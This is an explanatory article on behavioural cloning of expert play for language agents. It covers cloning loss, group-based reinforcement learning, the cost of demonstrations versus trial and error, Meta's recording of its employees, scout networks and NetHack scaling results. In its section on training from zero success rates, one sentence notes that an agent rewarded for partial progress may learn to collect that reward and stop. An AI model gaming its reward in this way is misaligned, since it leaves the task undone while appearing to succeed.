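# Behavioural cloning of expert play for language agents: data cost, compounding error and combination with reinforcement learning

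## Language agents, expert play and what it means to copy it

Behavioural cloning trains a model to imitate an expert. A log records each situation the expert meets during a task and the action the expert takes in it, and the model is trained with supervised learning to predict the action from the situation. Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning and one of the oldest. In the late 1980s, a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving. Developers now use the method on language agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns by writing commands or tool calls and reading the results. Some of these agents fix bugs in codebases, some play text games, and some work in a browser, as OpenAI's WebGPT did in 2021 after training on people's browsing sessions. The term "expert play" comes from games, but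 here it means the record of a capable player completing any of these tasks.

Cloning needs only recordings, without any scoring of the agent's behaviour or trial and error. Its two well-known weaknesses are that good recordings are expensive and that errors build up once the agent leaves the situations the expert met. How much either matters depends on the task, the expert, and the agent's other training.

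### The agent's loop

Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, is one example of a language agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the engineer Michael Bolin (2026), explains how it works. A program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and permissions, and the user's request. The model then responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the text grows until the model responds with a message and no tool call. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls, and when the text nears the limit of what the model can read, Codex replaces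 it with a shorter summary.

Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange, from the request to the final message. Papers on training agents mostly use it for one action and the reply to it, so a task with 50 turns has 50 of these pairs.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in notation that most of this literature shares. The agent receives a task x. At turn t it produces an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The state sₜ consists of the task and all actions and observations before turn t. A policy π gives the probability π(aₜ | sₜ) of each action in each state; here the policy is the language model. The episode ends when the agent signals that it has finished or when it reaches a turn limit. The full record is a trajectory, and the number of turns is the horizon, H. At the end, tests inspect the environment and return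 a reward of 1 or 0, regardless of how the agent got there.

In SWE-bench, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, x is a real bug report from a Python project such as django or scikit-learn. The agent's actions are searching and editing the code. A test suite hidden from the agent checks the final patch (*HE-SNR*, 2026).

An agent's action usually includes some reasoning written before the command. *ReAct* (2022), an early paper on mixing reasoning with tool use, treated this reasoning as an action that does not change the environment and so returns no observation. In cloning, the agent being trained, called the learner, copies the expert's reasoning as well as the commands, and any reasoning it later writes becomes part of every state that follows.

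### Who plays the expert

The expert is the person or system that supplies the actions to be copied. It can be a human, a program such as a chess engine or a route planner in a simulated building, or a stronger language model. In recent work on coding agents it is mostly a stronger model. For *SWE-Next* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini produced 3,700 selected trajectories of at most 40 steps each. For *SWE-Master* (2026), the experts were MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. An expert only needs to be better than the learner at the task. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert for its larger learner but, to save money, an open 32-billion-parameter model for its smaller one.

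Trainers seldom use all of the expert's demonstrations. Lauffer and colleagues discarded every trajectory whose patch failed any of the task's unit tests, a common step called rejection sampling. Most "pure" imitation of this kind therefore uses a little reward information, because the test results determine which demonstrations the learner is trained on.

### The cloning loss

Suppose a date parser crashes on 29 February and an expert fixes it in four turns. This demonstration gives four training examples, each pairing a state with the action the expert took in that state.

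| Turn | State (input) | Expert's action (target) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bug report | Search the code for the parser |
| 2 | The above, the search command, the matching lines | Edit the faulty line |
| 3 | The above, the edit, the confirmation | Run the tests |
| 4 | The above, the test command, "12 passed" | Submit the patch |

The behavioural cloning loss is the negative log-probability that the learner gives to the expert's actions, summed over turns:

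L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Each action is a string of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The log-probability of an action is therefore itself a sum, over its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, each predicted from the state and the tokens before it:

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σₖ log π(yₖ | sₜ, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

If the learner gives the four actions above probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.13, and more than half of it comes from the edit. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this sum. Practitioners also call this procedure supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The four examples need not be processed separately, because one pass of the model over the whole trajectory computes the probability of every token given everything before it. The loss counts every token equally, so a long paragraph of reasoning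 can outweigh the short command that decides whether the bug gets fixed.

The sum includes only tokens that the expert wrote. Search results and test output stay in the input, but a mask removes them from the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says this masking is essential because a model that learns to predict tool output may invent the output instead of calling the tool, while the loss keeps falling smoothly.

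Masking is still standard practice, but *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) challenges it. The study fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 demonstrations of work in a computer terminal, once with the environment's tokens masked and once without. Those tokens made up about 45% of the total. Right after cloning, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the mask and 4.4% without. After identical reinforcement learning, the unmasked version solved 7.2% and the masked version 5.6%. At 8 billion parameters, the unmasked version did worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 tries (27.0% against 23.6%). These gaps are small for a benchmark of 89 tasks, but the results are evidence against the idea that dropping the mask ruins an agent. One likely reason is that the surrounding program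 takes over at the end of each command, so the model has little opportunity to keep writing and invent the environment's reply.

### Reinforcement learning from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's trajectories with the learner's own. Much recent work on language agents builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For one task, the current policy makes a group of n attempts; DeepSeek used 16 per question when it trained its reasoning model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A checker scores each attempt, and attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, receives an advantage:

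Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every action in the two successes and lowers that of every action in the six failures. It also limits the gain, in any single update, from moving a token's probability away from its value when the policy made the attempts. Using the group average avoids the need for a second model, typically about as large as the first, which the older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains to estimate the expected reward.

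Without the limiter, the loss for one attempt is −A · log π(trajectory), as *Selective Rollout* (2026) writes it, with the environment's tokens masked here too. If A is 1 and an expert supplies the trajectory, this is the cloning loss. *DeepSeekMath* shows the connection with a single gradient formula for several training methods, in which supervised fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1. The methods differ in whose play produced the states and in whether the weight can be negative. Cloning never directly lowers an action's probability because it has no record of bad actions.

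The group method has two weaknesses that matter on long tasks. First, when every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so all advantages are zero and, as Su and colleagues point out, the group contributes nothing to the gradient. An agent therefore cannot learn this way from a task it never solves. Second, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, whereas a demonstration has a target for each turn. If an agent works well for 49 turns and then submits the wrong file, the update penalises all 50 actions equally. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to correct this.

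### KL divergence

Both kinds of training need a way to measure how far apart two policies are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, suppose an agent can either run the tests or submit immediately. If the expert, P, runs the tests 90% of the time and the learner, Q, runs them 50% of the time, then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, with natural logarithms. The order matters, since KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.51.

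The order of P and Q matters more at the extremes. If the learner always runs the tests, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because the learner gives zero probability to something the expert sometimes does, while KL(Q‖P) is only 0.11. Cloning minimises KL(P‖Q), because its loss, averaged over the expert's choices, equals KL(P‖Q) plus a constant that depends only on the expert. It therefore pushes the learner to cover everything the expert does, including rare habits.

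Reinforcement learning typically uses the divergence in the other order, as a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts a multiple of the current policy's divergence from a frozen reference, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning. Where there was a cloning stage, the penalty keeps the learner near the cloned policy. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for *DeepSeek-R1*, whose training also updated the reference to the latest policy every 400 steps.

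### Two neighbouring methods

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two main approaches by whether a human expert judges the agent's behaviour or demonstrates the task. Two other methods fall between these approaches, and both are easy to confuse with cloning.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, as cloning does, but uses them to infer a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent on that reward. The aim is to learn a goal that still applies in situations the expert never met, where a list of actions would not. However, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. An expert who always runs the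 tests before submitting might value working code, caution, or running commands for its own sake.

Training on preferences needs no demonstrations. Annotators see two outputs and pick the better one, which people find easier than writing a good output. The Bradley–Terry model, a common model of these choices, sets the probability that output 1 beats output 2 at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' rewards. An output whose reward is one point higher therefore wins about 73% of the time. Developers fit a reward model to the choices and then run reinforcement learning on it, or skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly, as in direct preference optimisation. Sun and van der Schaar count both as inverse reinforcement learning because both infer a goal from human evidence. Preference training is more clearly distinct from cloning, because cloning needs data that contain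 the right action, and preference data may not contain it.

### A task of 50 turns

Suppose a cloned agent has to fix a bug in a task that takes 50 turns, and on each turn it has a 1% chance of departing from the expert, meaning that it does something the expert would not have done in that state. Fifty turns is a realistic length, since most solved tasks in the data behind *SWE-Master* took between 20 and 60 turns, and Lauffer and colleagues put the upper end at about 80. The 1% is an assumption that favours the agent. It has to refer to what an action does rather than its exact wording, because matching the expert's 200-token action word for word 99% of the time would require the agent to get each token right with a probability of 99.995%.

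If departures are independent, the agent makes half a departure per task on average, and the chance of a run with none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly four runs in ten leave the expert's path. Some departures are harmless, such as opening an unnecessary file. Others, such as settling on the wrong file as the source of the bug, put the agent in a state that no demonstration contains, possibly with 40 turns still to go. The 1% rate no longer applies from there on, because it covers only states like those the expert visited.

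## What expert play costs and why copying it can still be the cheapest start

Cloning expert play can be the cheapest way to start even if the cloned agent leaves the expert's path in four runs out of ten, because without cloning the developer may start with an agent that almost never finishes the task. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows sometimes. When successes are rare enough, the developer pays for thousands of failed attempts before the first useful one, and even a well-paid expert can cost less. This argument rests on four claims, each open to objection.

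### The argument and the objections to it

A demonstration has a target for every turn, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt and usually much less. If the success rate is p, the result of an attempt carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

The outcome of an attempt that succeeds with probability p carries one bit of information at p = 0.5, but only 0.08 bits at p = 0.01 and 0.0015 bits at p = 0.0001. For a demonstration, the equivalent measure is the cloning loss, converted to bits. If the learner gives each of the expert's 50 actions a probability of one half, the demonstration carries 50 bits, as much as about 34,000 attempts at p = 0.0001.

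But many of those bits describe things that don't matter, such as the expert's phrasing or which of two harmless files the expert opened first. The reward measures exactly what the developer wants, and it is based on the learner's own behaviour, including mistakes that no demonstration contains. So the advantage of demonstrations is largest at the start and shrinks as the learner's success rate rises towards one half.

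Cloning also doesn't require the agent to succeed by chance before it can learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 64. Companies that build practice tasks for AI laboratories design their tasks to avoid this problem. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in and around that industry, and several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%.

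Developers have other ways to train an agent that starts with a 0% pass rate. One interviewee described mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks the model never passes at first become learnable as it improves on the rest. Developers can also reward partial progress, though the agent may learn to collect the partial reward and stop. Cloning, in contrast, requires demonstrations from a person, program or model that can already do the task.

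The third claim is that a pretrained model already has most of the skills and lacks mainly the format and the strategy. For example, a model trained on millions of programs can write a patch, but it may not follow the environment's limit of one command per turn or reproduce a bug before editing the code. A modest number of demonstrations can teach both. However, the more of the skill a model has, the less it needs an expert, because it will succeed fairly often by itself and a page of instructions may be enough to fix the format. The claim therefore supports cloning best when the model has the component skills but rarely combines them. It fails for skills that text seldom records, such as moving a mouse through a menu.

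Finally, developers can reuse demonstrations to train the next model or a larger one, whereas the learner's own attempts become outdated as its policy changes. Scored tasks are also reusable, and they stay useful for longer than demonstrations because a test suite can still grade a model that has surpassed the expert. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor, a company that sells expert data. Her corrections became unnecessary within about a week, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026).

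### Working the break-even

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. For an untrained agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts at 20 cents each, that is about $2,000. Half of such searches end within about 6,900 attempts, or $1,390, but one in twenty takes more than 30,000 and costs over $6,000.

An expert who needs h hours at an hourly wage w costs hw. The two routes cost the same when

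p = c / (hw).

A demonstration that takes an expert four hours at $100 an hour costs $400. The break-even success rate is then one in 2,000 attempts, and an agent that succeeds more often than that finds its own first success for less money on average. If the agent succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the demonstration costs a fifth as much as the agent's own search.

The answer depends most on task length. Suppose each turn has a 90% chance of being good enough and a single bad turn ruins the attempt, so an attempt of H turns succeeds with probability p = 0.9^H. Suppose also that an attempt costs 0.4 cents per turn, and that the expert takes five minutes per turn at $100 an hour.

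| Turns | Success rate | Agent's first success | Expert's demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | $0.11 | $83 |
| 50 | 0.5% | $39 | $417 |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | $15,000 | $833 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $1,667 |

The expert's cost grows in proportion to the length and the agent's grows exponentially. With q for the chance that a turn is good enough, the lines cross at

H = ln (expert's cost per turn / agent's cost per turn) / ln (1/q),

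which is 73 turns here. Doubling the expert's wage moves the crossing by less than seven turns. Raising q to 95% moves it to 149 turns, and 99% moves it to 760. The agent's starting skill therefore matters much more than the expert's pay.

Real agents can often undo a bad turn, so their success rate falls more slowly than in the table. An agent that has succeeded once is also far from trained. Reinforcement learning can then make further successes more frequent and so cheaper, while each demonstration still costs $400, or $400,000 for a thousand. How much the agent learns from demonstrations depends on their number and kind. The calculation is therefore most useful for deciding how to start.

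Twenty cents is also cheap for an attempt at a long task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) priced attempts at $15 per million tokens, then the public price of xAI's Grok 4. At that rate, an attempt of 100,000 tokens, which they called typical of advanced training tasks in August 2025, costs $1.50. They expected attempts to reach half a million tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 each. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the first success would then cost $75,000, and the success rate at which it costs the same as a $400 demonstration would rise to about one in 53. A laboratory's own costs are lower than the public price, which includes a margin. An estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put a long attempt at a hard programming task at 10 cents to $1 and the total for training on one such task at $10 to $1,000. A reader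 replied that the estimate seemed too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### What professionals and practice tasks cost

The wage in the formula varies widely. *60 Minutes* gave a typical range of $20 to $200 an hour, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). For more ordinary work, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offered $50–60 an hour to people with a degree and two or three years of experience. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, listed rates in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, five hours of an attorney's time cost $2,000, the same as the agent's 10,000 attempts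 at 20 cents each.

By the summer of 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $135 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. Its rival Handshake reported annualised revenue of over $1 billion in April, up from $550 million at the start of the year, according to Human Resources Director.

Only part of this money pays for demonstrations. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor's contractors, describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. The answer is a demonstration, and a grader can use the list to score other answers, which provides a reward. Programming needs less of this labour because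 a computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

The comparison with an expert's wage therefore has to include the cost of the grader. Barber and Denain found that most scored tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though complex software engineering tasks occasionally cost $20,000. The environment can cost extra. Website replicas cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT agent, according to the industry analysts SemiAnalysis. A faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack costs around $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights multiply prices by four or five.

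A developer with neither demonstrations nor graders thus pays about as much for one scored task as for a few hours of an expert's time, and must also pay for the model's attempts at the task. Erdil and colleagues estimate that these attempts cost $480 per task in one training run (64 attempts at $7.50 each) and $2,400 over five runs. They use this estimate to argue that laboratories should spend thousands of dollars on each task, but their company sells such tasks and would gain if laboratories agreed. A developer who already owns graders doesn't need to count their cost, which favours reinforcement learning over copying experts.

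Laboratories' choices roughly follow these costs. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that cloning is more practical where good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Another said that laboratories behind the leaders prefer cloning because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. The leaders spend heavily on the environments that supply reward. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Computing costs even more, and OpenAI's projected spending on it for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion. Customers who train smaller models see the same difference in their bills. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets a price of $100 per hour of training for its o4-mini model. OpenAI bills fine-tuning on examples by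 the number of tokens in the data, so a customer knows the price of cloning in advance.

Paying more does not guarantee expert data. A researcher told Barber and Denain that one of the hard parts is making sure that contractors do not use a language model to do the work. If they do, the laboratory pays a professional's wage for data it could have generated itself.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

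Recording experts who already work on computers adds almost nothing to the wage bill. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots, to train its models. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was to cover work-related apps and websites, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). An internal memo said the aim was to improve the models where they struggled to use computers as people do, for example in choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesperson said that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers and that Meta would not use the data to assess employees' performance.

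Employees could not opt out at first. Over 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme, and some feared it would capture passwords and immigration documents or help build their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month it suspended the whole programme after an engineer found that staff across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

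The recordings saved wages but reduced the employees' privacy and trust. They would also have needed more work before anyone could clone from them, because a stream of clicks contains states and actions but does not mark where one task ends and the next begins, what the person was trying to do, or whether they succeeded.

According to the newsletter The State of AI, Meta also moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers in the same months into a unit that wrote practice coding puzzles its models could not yet solve, then made the work voluntary about six weeks later.

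### Cheaper experts

Most developers avoid paying people for demonstrations when they can use a program instead. A program produces demonstrations for almost nothing and may play perfectly, but nobody can write one for most office work. Its demonstrations also lack reasons for the moves. And programs often use information that the learner cannot see, such as the full map of a building, so the learner may copy choices it has no basis to make.

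A stronger language model works on a much wider range of tasks and writes out its reasoning. Each accepted demonstration costs c/p, as it does for the learner, but p is far higher. If an attempt costs $7.50 and half of the attempts pass the tests, each accepted demonstration costs $15, against $400 for the person in the earlier example. The developer has to accept that model's blind spots and gets no demonstrations of tasks it cannot solve. The leading laboratories may have no stronger model to copy, but if their own reinforcement learning has already worked, they can reuse its successful attempts as training examples, as Barber and Denain describe.

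Existing recordings of people playing are also cheap, but they often don't include the players' actions. In 2022, OpenAI used a model to infer the missing key presses in Minecraft videos.

### Scouts that explore first

Another kind of expert learns the task from scratch. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma et al., January 2026) proposed having very small neural networks, called "scouts", explore the task, because a language model explores slowly and uses a lot of compute. The language model then clones the scouts' play before starting its own reinforcement learning.

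The study used six games: a choice between two slot machines, crossing a frozen lake with holes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 4 × 4 Sudoku, a 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube and the number game 2048. Some had several difficulty levels, making ten settings in all. The games are deliberately unlike the text a language model learns from. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted written descriptions of Sokoban positions much worse than random guessing among the possible symbols.

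Each scout had about 10,000 parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the language model's size, and ran on an ordinary processor. It received the bare position and chose from a short list of moves. Wang and colleagues trained scouts with two standard reinforcement learning methods, picked the better one for each game, and recorded 4,000 of its trajectories. A converter built from the environment's interface turned the positions and moves into dialogue. The scouts produced no reasoning, so the reasoning section of each reply was left empty.

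The language model learned to imitate these dialogues in three passes over the data. It then played the games for 200 steps of proximal policy optimisation, now with an instruction to write its reasoning before each move. The table gives success rates for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way and for the same model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

| Game | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Cloned | Cloned, then reinforcement learning |
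|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, no slipping | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Rubik's Cube, three rotations | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Sudoku | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Average of all ten settings | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

These results largely fit the break-even. On the frozen lake, the untrained model succeeded a quarter of the time, and reinforcement learning alone came close to the full method. On Sudoku, reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. A 7-billion-parameter model that began Sudoku with a success rate of 0.08 reached 0.74 with reinforcement learning alone. But the starting rate does not explain everything. The 3-billion-parameter model began one-box Sokoban at 0.13 and reached only 0.37 with reinforcement learning alone.

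Cloning contributed more in some games than in others. On the cube, it supplied nearly all of the skill. On Sudoku, the cloned model solved fewer than a third of the puzzles, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to raise its score to 0.97. This supports the idea that demonstrations can be worth collecting even when the cloned policy is poor. The effect was clearer in a version of the study that used pictures instead of text. On Sokoban, the cloned model scored 0.36, well below the 0.57 that reinforcement learning reached alone, but further training raised it to 0.95.

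Wang and colleagues measured GPU time on the hardest cube setting. Reinforcement learning alone took 24 GPU-hours for its 200 steps and reached a score of 0.14. The full method took 9.6 GPU-hours, 60% less, and reached 0.90. Cloning took 1.6 of those hours and the same number of reinforcement learning steps took 8. The scout needed no GPU time because it trained in ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The reinforcement learning steps ran faster because the model had cloned replies without reasoning and so wrote less. The 60% saving understates the advantage of cloning because it compares equal numbers of steps and ignores the difference in scores. Cloning had already reached 0.89, so the 8 hours of reinforcement learning that followed added only 0.01.

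A weak scout can be enough, but only where the language model's later reinforcement learning can make up the difference. Wang and colleagues stopped training one set of scouts a tenth of the way through, when they solved 55% of Sudoku puzzles and 34% of the cubes. The language model that cloned them still reached 0.98 on Sudoku after its own reinforcement learning, but it reached only 0.60 on the cube, compared with 0.90 when it cloned fully trained scouts.

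Cloning also helped when one model had to learn several games. A model that copied scouts from five games together and then practised the games one after another averaged 0.91, compared with 0.37 for the practice alone.

The study compares its 0.86 with 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that had no training on these games. The scouts are a more informative comparison, because the better of the two scout methods averaged 0.83 by itself. Anyone who only wanted to win these games could have stopped after the first stage. The method is useful if the skill is needed inside a language model and a tiny network can explore the environment. Such an environment has positions that fit into a short list of numbers, few possible moves, and a simulator that takes little compute and gives rewards. A codebase or an office browser session has no such compact description, so there the expert is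 still usually a person or a stronger model.

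## How skill depends on the number and kind of demonstrations

Researchers have trained agents on as few as 78 demonstrations and on as many as 55 billion recorded moves. Most of that range comes from differences in how much the model had learned before training on expert play. The content of the demonstrations also matters, because some faults in the data persist no matter how much is added.

### Learning from expert play alone

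The 55 billion moves come from *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, in which Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) cloned experts in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon for every attempt. The Atari experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each supplied about a billion moves. The NetHack expert was AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules. An existing dataset held 3 billion of its moves, and the researchers ran the program until they had 55 billion. A person making one move a second without rest would need more than 1,700 years to make that many.

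The learners were not language models. They started from random weights and had between 1,000 and 200 million parameters. A fixed amount of computing, C, can train either a large network on few moves or a small network on many. For each of several budgets, the researchers trained networks of up to 12 sizes and measured the cloning loss on held-out games. The best size N and the best number of moves D both grew with the budget as power laws:

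N ∝ C^α and D ∝ C^β

In NetHack, the exponent for network size (α) was 0.61 and the exponent for the number of expert moves (β) was 0.39. They add up to 1 because training a network of size N on D moves takes about 6ND operations. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4 times larger and train on about 2.5 times as many moves. Choosing the best size by game score instead of loss gave exponents of 0.51 and 0.49, which means increasing both network size and data about threefold. The error ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the exact split is uncertain, but both estimates imply that a bigger network needs more expert play.

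In all nine games, the score also rose smoothly as the loss fell. This was not guaranteed, because the loss counts every move equally and a single bad move can end a game of NetHack. Tuyls and colleagues used their curves to forecast the loss and score of larger NetHack runs before training them. The loss was almost exactly as forecast, and the scores were slightly higher than forecast.

Their best NetHack agent scored 7,784 points, 1.7 times the 4,504 of the best earlier agent trained only on recordings. AutoAscend, the program it copied, averages 17,274, more than twice the clone's score. The fitted curve flattens well below the expert's score, which suggests that more data of the same kind would not close the gap. Another agent reached 10,588 by adding reinforcement learning to cloning. In Atari, the clones reached their experts' average scores except in Space Invaders, where the training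 budgets were too small.

### NetHack for language agents

Pretrained language models play NetHack poorly, even though their training data includes text about it. The game has over 200 actions and lasts 10,000 to 100,000 steps, according to *AutoMem* (2026). Language agents are usually scored on progression. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, this runs from 0% at the start to 100% for winning, and depends on the agent's dungeon level or experience level, whichever is further along. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, had the highest score in an early round, at 1.57%.

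Newer models have not got much further. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models without training on the game. The models averaged 0.69% when they chose individual commands and 1.98% when they could call 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The strongest model, GPT-5, was released in 2025 and reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with the skills, but the dungeon has more than 50 levels.

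The same researchers recorded 1,024 games played by Gemma-4-31B with the skills and trained two smaller models to imitate them in a single pass. Llama-3.1-8B's average progress through the game rose from 1.59% to 3.49%, about the same as with reinforcement learning alone (3.45%). Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 1.49% to 3.41%, less than with reinforcement learning alone (4.36%). Cloning followed by reinforcement learning brought Llama to 4.46% and Qwen to 5.25%. Cloning about a thousand games therefore more than doubled both models' progress, but they still did not get far beyond the start of the game.

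### Small selected sets

Far fewer demonstrations can produce large gains on office-like tasks. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 demonstrations of programming and research work. Sixty of the requests came from the daily work of developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from real code changes on GitHub. Four PhD students worked through each request with GPT-5 in a command-line program until they had completed it. The table compares the resulting model's score on AgencyBench, a benchmark of ten tasks, with the scores of GLM-4.5 fine-tuned on three existing collections.

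| Data for fine-tuning GLM-4.5 | Samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 |
| AFM web agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| AFM code agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 |

Two of the larger collections made the model worse. Xiao and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity, but their evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The 78 demonstrations average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. The collections also differ in more than size, since LIMI's demonstrations cover the same two kinds of work as the benchmark and use the same command-line program as the test. The paper's example request, for a browser version of the board game Gomoku with an increasingly strong computer opponent, closely matches one of the ten test tasks. On other benchmarks, without the command-line program, the average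 score rose only from 48.7 to 50.0.

Other studies report good results from small sets. *C-World* (2026) used 1,170 samples, each showing only the first step of a task, in which the agent must find and call the right tool. The resulting models scored up to 30.05% on a tool-calling benchmark, more than models trained on datasets about a hundred times larger. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026), small agents completed 72.4% of unseen tasks after 404 demonstrations and 76.9% after 808, so doubling the data reduced failures by only about a sixth. The expert completed 88.1%.

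### Why pretraining changes the arithmetic

A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the demonstrations, including how to read the screen. If the model is pretrained, the demonstrations only have to make the right behaviour more probable.

Suppose a model checks its work before submitting in 1% of tasks, and each demonstration is ten times as probable if the model has the checking habit as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration then multiplies the odds of checking by ten. Three demonstrations raise the odds from 1:99 to about 10:1, or a probability of 91%. Fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows how a handful of demonstrations can change a habit. A handful is not enough if the model initially gives the right behaviour almost no probability, as in much of NetHack.

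*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained language agents with 5 to 50 million parameters from random weights, using only successful demonstrations by larger models. Without pretraining, the agents had to learn both English and the task from these demonstrations. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they completed 0.8% to 3.4% of tasks after training on the smallest set of demonstrations and 49.6% to 58.0% after the largest, which contained 42,579 decisions. In a household game, the 10-million-parameter agent completed 5.2% of tasks after the smallest set, only 7.5% after 8,020 decisions, and 67.2% after 63,379.

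### Keeping only the successes

Discarding failed demonstrations does more than remove bad examples, because it changes how often each action appears. Let Q(s, a) be the expert's chance of completing the task after taking action a in state s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a among the successful demonstrations is

π(a | s, success) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · Q(s, b)

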